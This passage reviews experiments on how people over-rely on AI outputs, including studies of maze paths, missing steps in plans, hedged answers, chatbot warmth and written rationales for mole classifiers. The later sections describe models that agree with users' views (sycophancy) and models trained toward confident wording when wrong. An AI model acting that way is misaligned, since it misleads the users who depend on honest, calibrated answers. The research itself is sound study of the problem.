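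In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take real effort to solve, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits and gave more right answers. The line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in easy mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had also predicted an effect in the medium mazes. Without the line, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones, as one would expect if they relied on the AI to avoid the work.

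Another experiment replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These described the route just as completely, but people who received them accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and did no better than people who received only the AI's answer. In an exploratory test that made errors easier to spot, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

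The researchers recruited the second group later instead of assigning people at random to the line or the written directions, which weakens the comparison between the two formats. A separate experiment had a consistent result, though. Participants chose between 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and fewer credits for a maze with one, and they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted line than for written directions.

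A more serious limit is that these mazes were unusually easy to check. The line showed every step of the route, so mistakes were easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative tasks, which often have no single right answer. If they do, a long report is more like the written directions than the line. For each claim, the manager has to find the matching rule in the official guidance and compare the two. If that takes six minutes, checking all 20 claims takes two hours. If she could have worked out the answers from the guidance in two and a half hours, the report saves her at most half an hour unless she skips the checks.

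A full check also takes longer when the text is longer, but she has no more free time to do it. If the model had given her 40 claims, five checks would cover an eighth of them instead of a quarter. The extra 20 claims might be useful, but they wouldn't make the answer safer to rely on.

### Explanations that settle the question

Some claims are much easier to check than others. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer. For a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation truthfully describes how the machine reached that answer.

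Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier experiments and noted whether people given an AI's answers and explanations had outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 24 of the comparisons, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification. Typically it showed which words or numbers had most influenced the prediction. People outperformed both in only three of these 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five comparisons, including the maze study, Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did allow verification, and people outperformed both every time. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and five comparisons are few.

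Two examples illustrate the difference. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the supporting sentence from a trusted source, the reader needs nothing more to check the answer. If a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the classification is right. The review may go on to call the film terrible, in which case the highlighted praise makes a wrong answer seem plausible.

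The manager's report contains both sorts of claim. She can check the length of the notice period against one passage of the guidance, but whether a letting agent is worth the fee is a judgement, and nobody can yet verify a forecast of next year's rents. She also needs to know enough to recognise the right passage. A notice rule that applies only to lodgers would look convincing to someone who doesn't know that lodgers and tenants have different rights.

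Recommendations are particularly hard to verify because they involve a comparison. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which the task is to find the exit with the shortest path. They expect that showing the shortest paths to all the exits would help, but that showing a path to only one would not, since the reader would still have to measure the others. They have not tested this, but the same problem arises when a report recommends a fixed-term tenancy and gives four good reasons for it. Even if all four are true, a monthly tenancy could be better.

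The limits of checking the maze also help to explain why omissions are so hard to catch. If the AI's line crosses a wall, its route is wrong, but that does not show that the maze has no solution. Similarly, checking a report's claims can reveal an error, but cannot show that the report is complete, even if every claim is true.

People who can tell when an AI is wrong still have to find the right answer themselves. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right on only 10% of images, but its explanations let people recognise perfectly when it is right. Someone who classifies 80% of images correctly alone would reach 82% with this help, and someone who classifies 50% correctly would reach 55%.

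### Measuring reliance on text

Researchers have trouble defining how much someone relied on a text. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the machine's. But if a manager copies an AI report's section on deposits into her notes, rewrites the section on notice and ignores the one on tax, she has neither agreed nor disagreed with the report. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a shifting unit of reliance, because people may adopt a phrase, a sentence or just the general direction. Someone can also accept an argument but reject the recommendation it supports.

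The switch fraction also requires a first answer and a moment when the person could change it. The manager had no first answer, and a long conversation has no such moment. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have the same problems, and they also require every answer to be either right or wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several substitutes. One is edit distance, the fewest words or letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text gives a figure between zero and one. A low figure means the person kept most of the model's wording.

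Another is similarity of meaning. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and near zero if they are unrelated. Researchers can compute it for single sentences and for whole paragraphs. If a writer rewords every sentence but keeps the model's argument, the score may be lower for single sentences than for whole paragraphs.

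Neither measure depends on whether the text was right. Suppose the model writes "The notice period for tenants is two months", but the correct period is one month. Two people use the sentence in their own reports:

| Their version | Edit distance in words | The model's error |
|---|---|---|
| "The notice period for tenants is one month." | 2/8 = 25% | corrected |
| "Anyone who rents has to warn the landlord two months ahead." | 9/11 = 82% | repeated |

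The second writer relied on the model far less than the first, as measured by edit distance, but only she repeated its mistake. Measuring similarity of meaning would probably not distinguish the two writers, since both versions are about how much notice tenants must give. These measures show how much a person took from the model, but overreliance depends on whether they should have taken it.

Measuring acceptance by component comes closer to that. Researchers divide the output into claims, steps or suggestions and record which ones the person kept, changed or dropped. If they also know which components were wrong, they can calculate the share of wrong ones the person kept. If two of the manager's 20 claims are wrong and she keeps 18, including one of the wrong ones, her 90% agreement rate is much less informative than the share of errors she caught, which is one in two. The drawback is the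 labour of dividing up every text and judging its parts.

Researchers can also track checking directly, for example by recording whether people open the sources or ask follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy use with little checking may signal overreliance even when conventional measures don't indicate it. However, these records can overcount or undercount checking, since a reader may open a source without reading it or check a claim from memory.

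Researchers plant a mistake in the AI's output, or take something out, and check whether the flaw remains in the finished work. Because they know exactly what was wrong, this gives the clearest evidence of overreliance, but only for the kind of mistake they chose.

For conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's output a person adopts from one turn to the next. For advice with no agreed right answer, they would check whether the person achieved their goal, perhaps weeks later, and count it as overreliance if the person relied on the model and did not. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes in general, because a patient who sees the best doctor in the world may still be unlucky. Similarly, the charity's first tenant may stop paying rent even if everything in the report was sound.

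### What people left out of their plans

Two studies have applied similarity measures to free writing, and one of them also introduced deliberate omissions. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events (a staff retreat, an office open house for job candidates, a camping trip and a dinner party). Participants received advice written by GPT-4 for each event, from which the researchers had secretly removed a key step. For example, the retreat advice left out catering, and the dinner party advice left out invitations. The researchers warned participants that such systems can make mistakes and awarded $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

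In the first experiment, in February and March 2024, 200 participants could ask for the advice, and they did so for 81% of the events. In the second, from August to October 2024, the researchers assigned 300 people at random to receive advice on two of the events or to plan them alone. This time each piece of advice was missing three steps.

| | First experiment: asked for advice | First experiment: declined it | Second experiment: received advice | Second experiment: no advice |
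|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans more than 80% similar to the advice | 53% | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| Steps of a model plan that people included | 55.0% | 27.4% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Removed steps that people included | 15.2% | 30.5% | 17.9% | 24.7% |

The second experiment is better evidence of the effect of advice, because people who choose to ask for help may differ from people who don't. On average, the advice made plans 12 percentage points more complete, but it also made people about seven points less likely to include a step that the model had left out. People who got advice therefore made more omission errors but did better overall, as the aided students did in the flight task.

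Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people with advice did not check it thoroughly. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the experiment recorded what people wrote, not what they checked. Even people without advice left out three quarters of the removed steps, so many of them either didn't think of these steps or didn't consider them worth writing down. Someone could read the advice carefully, find no errors and still not think of a missing step such as catering. Reading more closely would not have helped this person notice the omission, but listing the steps herself before seeing the advice might have.

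GPT-4 both wrote the advice and judged whether a plan contained each step, which also casts some doubt on the scoring. If it recognised its own wording more readily than people's, it would have overstated how complete the copied plans were. That would not easily explain why people with advice scored lower on the removed steps.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, looked for subtler influence. Their 47 participants read an O. Henry story about a man waiting for a friend he last saw 20 years earlier, then wrote an analysis of the man's decision to wait and a retelling of the ending from the friend's point of view. Each participant had an AI suggestion for one of the two pieces, either a complete answer for the analysis or an outline for the retelling.

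People who write about the same story use some of the same words whether or not they have seen a suggestion. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had never seen it, as a baseline. They measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the suggestion was 9.3% for people who had not seen it and 10.8% for those who had. Similarity of sentence structure and sentiment was also higher for those who had seen it, but the increase in similarity of meaning, from 0.64 to 0.68, could easily be due to chance.

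These effects are small, and the researchers call their tests exploratory. The complete answer had more influence than the outline, which raised only the match in sentiment. But each format came with a different task, so the tasks may explain the difference. Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned the direction it gave them and only 10 mentioned wording, so a search for copied sentences would miss much of its influence.

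The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so participants in this study had no planted error to miss. The study measured adoption, as the researchers say, and adopting a sound interpretation of a story is not a mistake. But doing so might still matter to a teacher who set the exercise to find out what the student thought.

### Where text is easier to check than a label

Text is also easier to check in some ways. A prediction of "Malignant, 82%" gives a doctor nothing to examine except the mole. If a language model writes that the mole may be melanoma because its border is irregular, she can look at the border. If the border is smooth, she has found a mistake without having to know the diagnosis. Unlike a single label, a long answer may also contradict itself.

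In four of the five comparisons on Fok and Weld's list where people working with an AI did better than either could alone, the AI explained its answer with written reasons, and in two of those four the reasons were interactive. Written reasons also failed to produce this gain in other comparisons, including one experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions about long documents. The successes came from questions with short or multiple-choice answers, so they show that text can help people check a single answer, but not that people can check a long document as successfully. Interactive explanations also take more time and effort to use.

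When open-ended text is partly correct, a reader can keep the good parts and fix the rest. The manager can keep 18 claims and correct two, while a doctor can only accept or reject the prediction "malignant". People who planned events with GPT-4's help produced fuller plans even though the advice they got had gaps, and a person who knows about the gaps can fill them and still benefit from the fuller plan.

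Some open-ended output is also easy to test. If the model writes a spreadsheet formula for the rent, the manager can try it on a month for which she already knows the total. A wrong result shows that the formula is wrong, though a right one doesn't prove that it will work in a leap year. And she can ask the model what else a landlord has to do. That takes a few seconds and may well bring up the gas inspection, but the answer comes from the same model that left the inspection out the first time.

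## How confident and conversational wording affects trust

The charity manager has time to check five of the 20 claims in her report, and she will probably choose the ones that sound doubtful. This helps her find errors only if wrong claims sound more doubtful than right ones. A language model can give the same answer in one flat sentence, a long explanation or a friendly chat. Researchers have varied the wording while keeping the answer the same, to see how much the wording affects whether people believe it.

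Wording can change how much people trust a model overall, or help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, but a reader thinks each has a 90% chance of being right, which is 30 points too high. If the model sounded less sure throughout, she might lower every estimate to 60%. Her estimates would then be correct on average, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check. To help her with that, the wording would have to differ between right and wrong answers.

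### Fluency and length

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake polished writing for reliable content. A 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, summarised in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), provides some evidence for this. People who mainly used a chatbot were highly confident even when their accuracy was low, and several thought it more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". But chatbots and search engines differ in many ways besides fluency, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fluency.

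The best evidence on what readers can tell from the text alone comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 American participants each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. They then worked out how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' default explanations, the results were these:

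| Model | Using the model's own probabilities | Using readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but readers received very little of that information. Readers also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. The experiment probably exaggerates this overestimate, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who assumed an ordinary mix of questions would have expected higher accuracy.

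In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still in long ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% for the long version and 57% for the shortest). The content also varied somewhat, since a longer explanation has room for more reasons, but if those reasons had helped readers judge the answers, the 54% should have been higher.

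A classifier's label has no length, so it can't produce this effect unless a developer attaches written reasons to it.

### Stated certainty

In the same experiment, the researchers told each model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its token probabilities, and readers' confidence rose and fell with the stated confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figure was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which barely indicates confidence. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may well be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be.

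A classifier's displayed score can have the same effect. The fact-checkers who saw GPT-4o's probabilities spent much less time on statements marked 100% than on those marked 50%. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that low displayed confidence led people to reject even accurate recommendations, and that people considered the system more useful when it displayed high confidence. The main difference between scores and wording is that developers can test a score directly against outcomes, while a phrase like "fairly sure" gives them no number to test.

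Developers could choose a phrase such as "not sure" according to the model's token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose phrase happened to match the probability, so that "not sure" went with a low one. Participants' estimates became better calibrated, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because knowing that an answer was doubtful helped little when they had no better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

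Training may make models less likely to express doubt. When people rate a chatbot's answers for training, a rater who can't check two answers may well prefer the one that sounds sure. If enough raters do this, training will make the model sound sure more often, including when it is wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers prompted GPT-3 to state its certainty. The stated certainty matched the model's accuracy poorly, especially when the stated certainty was very high. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing *Relying on the Unreliable*, still describe current models as often defaulting to confident text and unable to express uncertainty reliably.

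### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues tested how people who can check other sources respond to AI answers that express doubt. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw an answer from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July and chosen the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other read general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical.

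| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. People who read first-person hedges were, however, less willing to use the system again than people who read general ones. This may be because the two groups interpreted the hedges differently. About 21% of people who read first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of people who read general ones. The general-hedge group more often thought the question was hard or the sources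 conflicted.

The hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right, so they gave participants no clue about which answers to reject. They could still raise accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and other sources were better. An exploratory analysis compares hedged and plain answers within each group:

| Share of final answers that were right | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
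|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, plain answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, hedging lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better AI, hedging at random would lower their accuracy once the AI was wrong on fewer than about 26% of questions (3.0 ÷ 11.4). For the general hedges, the same calculation gives 43%. These rough figures come from small groups, but they suggest that a fairly accurate model should hedge only where it is more likely to be wrong. In its design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, Microsoft now offers first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can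 backfire and need testing with actual users.

Much of the overreliance remained when the AI hedged its answers. When the AI was wrong, people without access to it answered correctly 65% of the time, well above the rate in either hedged group. About 93% of those without access reported searching the internet for a typical question, compared with 19% of people who saw unhedged AI answers.

A low score beside a classifier's label could have the same effect as a hedge. But it could not easily reproduce any difference in effect between "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear", because people cannot tell from a percentage whether the difficulty lies in the program or in the case.

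### A friendly manner

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe false health claims. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a set of samples, received an answer containing false information, and rated the assistant's credibility. The assistant was either highly conversational or not very conversational. Each version came with one of four arrangements for checking, with about 60 people in each of the eight combinations.

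People who got the conversational version trusted it more. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, that some of the claims were absurd, including one that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar attribute the extra trust to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A chatty assistant seems less like a machine, so people are less inclined to hold these shortcomings against it.

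The four arrangements were no way to check the information, a small icon warning that it might be wrong, an optional button for checking it, and a compulsory one that people had to click before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, which would make the optional button look more effective than it is. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone assigned to it clicked.

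Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. People might also lose trust in a true answer after clicking a button labeled as a way to check it, or they might gain trust if the check confirmed the answer. An experiment with only false answers can't show whether a tool makes people more accurate or just more suspicious.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. Each participant used either a warm chatbot or a neutral one throughout. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, and the chatbot's wrong version of the answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could open any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited.

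When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and some people always checked while others never did. They earned 10p for each question they answered, so they had little financial incentive to check another website. Earlier studies of warmth had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its guidance was worse.

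A chatbot that remembers its user might have a stronger effect, since it can ask about a problem from last week and fit its answer to what it has stored. Neither experiment tests this, because one used a single prompt and the other used six questions in one sitting.

The beliefs about machines that Liao and Sundar describe also affect how people respond to labels, even though a label can't hold a conversation. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults a system that flags misinformation. Participants' trust in the system depended on how strongly the interface made them think of algorithms as objective and precise, and how strongly it made them think of algorithms as lacking human judgement. A label can therefore gain trust from the first belief, but has few ways to weaken the second.

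### Signs of thought

Many recent models generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before their answer. This text becomes part of the input for the final answer and tends to make it more accurate. Users may see all of the text, a summary, or just a status message such as "analysing". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing users the chain of thought encourages them to defer to the model.

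Lack and colleagues argue that users defer to a model only if they believe both that it can exercise judgement and that its judgement is better than their own. Text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection Y" encourages the first belief because it resembles a person thinking. That belief is not enough by itself, since people know that other humans can think but wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues think that publicity about AI outperforming experts has made the second belief common. Someone who holds both beliefs may let the model's reasons replace her own. She may also assume that a model that is good at one task is good at others, for example that a program that detects pneumonia well is a good diagnostician in general.

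The steps a model shows may also not be the ones that produced its answer. Lack and colleagues therefore want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models for their reasons. Their paper is conceptual and includes no new experiment, and they concede that evidence from everyday use is mostly anecdotal.

The main objection is that visible steps can expose a mistake whether or not they are faithful, which is in line with Fok and Weld's argument about verification. If the manager reads "since the property is in Scotland" in the chain of thought, and the flat is in England, she has found the source of several errors. Lack and colleagues reply that even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer does not ensure that people will reject the answer. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same right and wrong answers with and without the steps, including some steps with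 mistakes that a careful reader could find.

People also tend to judge quality by apparent effort. In one experiment, participants took a moderate delay before an AI's response as a sign of deliberation, according to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You*. During the longest delays, around 20 seconds, some wondered whether their internet connection had failed, although overall trust stayed high.

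Quick responses can also impress people. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, by Colombatto and Fleming, reports seven experiments in which participants watched a human or an AI make decisions and judged how confident the agent was in each one. Participants thought agents were more confident when the agents responded quickly, as Colombatto explains in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. The two findings are compatible, because someone can take a fast answer as a sign of certainty and a slow one as a sign of care. However, a chatbot's response time may depend on how busy its server is rather than on certainty or care.

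Participants also judged the AI to be more confident than the human when the two behaved identically. This difference appeared in visual and general knowledge tasks, but was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions. When the researchers changed participants' beliefs about the agents' abilities, the participants' judgements of confidence also changed. The effect didn't depend on conversation or persuasive prose, so people may assume that a program is confident before they read any explanation. They could attribute extra confidence to a classifier that shows only "malignant" as much as to a chatbot.

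### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a model picks up a user's view from her question and repeats it, she misses the disagreement that might have made her check the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a loop in which agreement reinforces what users already believe and discourages them from examining it. Their paper is a review and does not measure how many wrong answers people accept for this reason.

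Suppose the manager is 60% sure that she is allowed to keep a tenant's deposit in the charity's own account. She asks a model that answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, regardless of what the user thinks. If it agrees with her, she should multiply her odds of 1.5 to 1 by 4, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. Now suppose the model repeats the user's view half the time and otherwise answers as before. It will agree with her in 90% of cases where she is right and 60% of cases where she is wrong.

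| | Independent model | Model that repeats her view half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when she is right | 80% | 90% |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| How sure she should be after it agrees | 86% | 69% |
| How often it contradicts her | 44% | 22% |

If she doesn't know about this habit, she will be 86% sure when she should be 69% sure. She will also see half as many contradictions, and the model will confirm three times as many of her mistakes.

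Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both miss these errors, because they leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong.

A classifier that receives only a photograph of a mole can't adjust its answer to match the doctor's opinion, because that opinion is not part of its input. It may still agree with her wrong diagnosis by coincidence, and she may well accept the label without checking. The manager can get some of the same protection by asking where a landlord must keep a deposit, without mentioning where she hopes to keep it.

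## What happens when written reasons are added to a prediction

A hospital could connect its mole classifier to a language model. The classifier would still choose between "malignant" and "benign", and the language model would give the doctor a written rationale, meaning a few lines in ordinary language that explain the recommendation. Several research teams have compared recommendations with and without a rationale. Their experiments come close to directly testing what text adds to a single prediction, because most of them keep the recommendation the same and vary only the text around it.

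In 2021, before language models were used this way, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations of a classifier's answers, such as highlighted words in a review, made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. A language model's reasons are much easier to follow than highlighted words, which could make its errors either easier to catch or more convincing.

### Why accuracy alone can mislead

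When there are only two options, following a right recommendation gives a right answer and following a wrong one gives a wrong answer. The effect of a rationale on accuracy is therefore

change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

Here a is the share of recommendations that are right, r is the increase in how often people follow the right ones, and w is the increase in how often they follow the wrong ones.

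Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 moles, and written reasons make doctors five percentage points more likely to follow it in every case. They will follow four more right labels and one more wrong label, and so get three more diagnoses right overall. A notice telling them to trust the classifier a little more would have produced the same gain, so the gain doesn't show that the reasons helped them judge the labels. To find out whether reasons improve judgement, researchers have to measure separately how much they increase doctors' likelihood of following right labels (r) and wrong ones (w). If the reasons work as intended, r should be well above w, and ideally w should be negative.

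### Reasons for right and wrong labels

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In spring 2024, 623 people without medical training read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each was a melanoma or a nevus, which is a harmless mole. A classifier also gave an answer for each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 10 of the 12, close to its usual accuracy.

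The researchers assigned people at random to one of four formats. Some saw the classifier's answer with only a confidence score. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer most, or similar photographs with the same label. The last group read reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw the advice:

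| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The losses are in percentage points, though press accounts such as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) give them as percentages, so 21.1% could be misread as a share of the earlier accuracy. With 10 right answers and two wrong ones, the figures in the bottom row average (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65, which matches the overall gain of 7.7 points.

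Adding written reasons to the bare answer raised r by 4.8 points and w by 6.5 points. People who read the reasons therefore lost the most accuracy when the AI was wrong, but because it was usually right, they still gained the most overall. By the formula, reasons with these effects would lower accuracy only if the AI were right on fewer than about 58% of photographs.

A missed melanoma also lowers accuracy by the same amount as a false alarm. Across all four formats, seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points and left accuracy on melanomas almost unchanged. The average gain is therefore a poor measure of how many cancers people would catch.

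The evidence that written reasons make wrong advice more harmful is limited. Each person saw only two wrong answers. After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, the extra loss of accuracy from written reasons was about six points. This loss could be due to chance, as could the extra gain when the AI was right. The two effects combined were statistically significant, meaning that people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right if they had read its reasons. This would be expected if the reasons made people defer to the AI more.

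The quality of the written reasons seems to have mattered little. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text improved about 11 points more than those who saw a heat map, and about nine points more than those who saw photographs. When the explanation was good, there was no clear difference between text and pictures. People therefore seem to have trusted poor written explanations more than equally poor visual ones.

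In one of the misleading cases, for example, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. A reader who checked this against the photograph could well have found it true. The mistake was inferring cancer from the asymmetry, and people without medical training had little way of checking that inference. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often relied on ones that were unclear or only partly present.

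The instructions to GPT-4V probably made its reasons more convincing. The researchers gave it the classifier's label, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else. These instructions excluded evidence against the label, such as "the border looks regular, which counts against melanoma". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

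### Stronger persuasion, same accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive reasons do more harm. In March 2025 they had GPT-4o predict from short profiles whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain income. It was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. The researchers showed its predictions to 320 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 profiles from one of the two tasks and learned the right answer after each. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also read neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive reasons, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

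Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as the reasons became more persuasive. People who read reasons relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that the more persuasive texts may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they differed from ordinary chatbot answers in more than persuasiveness.

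Reliance can easily increase without a detectable change in accuracy. If people followed every prediction five percentage points more often and the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people in each group and 20 judgements per person, chance would produce a gap that large between two groups about one time in five. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that reasons changed what people did than that they left accuracy unchanged.

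### Questions that reasons can't settle

Study time affects a student's chance of passing but doesn't determine whether they pass. This may explain why the reasons in the last experiment didn't help people catch errors, since even a reader who checked the reasons would not have known whether the prediction was right.

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used similar tasks. People predicted someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with help from a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many simple decision trees. The classifier was right on 76% of the income cases and 62% of the reoffending cases. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each feature in the profile might have led to the classifier's prediction. For a defendant charged with a felony, for example, it wrote that felonies are associated with more severe criminal behaviour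 and so raise the chance of reoffending.

Some people saw only the prediction, others saw all the analyses at once, and others saw them one at a time. Neither way of presenting the analyses significantly improved accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-4 didn't have access to the random forest's calculations, so its analyses were plausible justifications, not a record of how the classifier reached its answer. They also asked GPT-4 only how the features could support the prediction, so readers had to work out for themselves what counted against it.

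The longest-running dispute about rationales concerns a task even more open to judgement. In a field experiment, 228 people screened 48 submissions to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge from MIT Solve, a platform that supports social enterprises. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a submission was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were factual, and others called for personal judgement. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a bare recommendation, or with a recommendation and a rationale.

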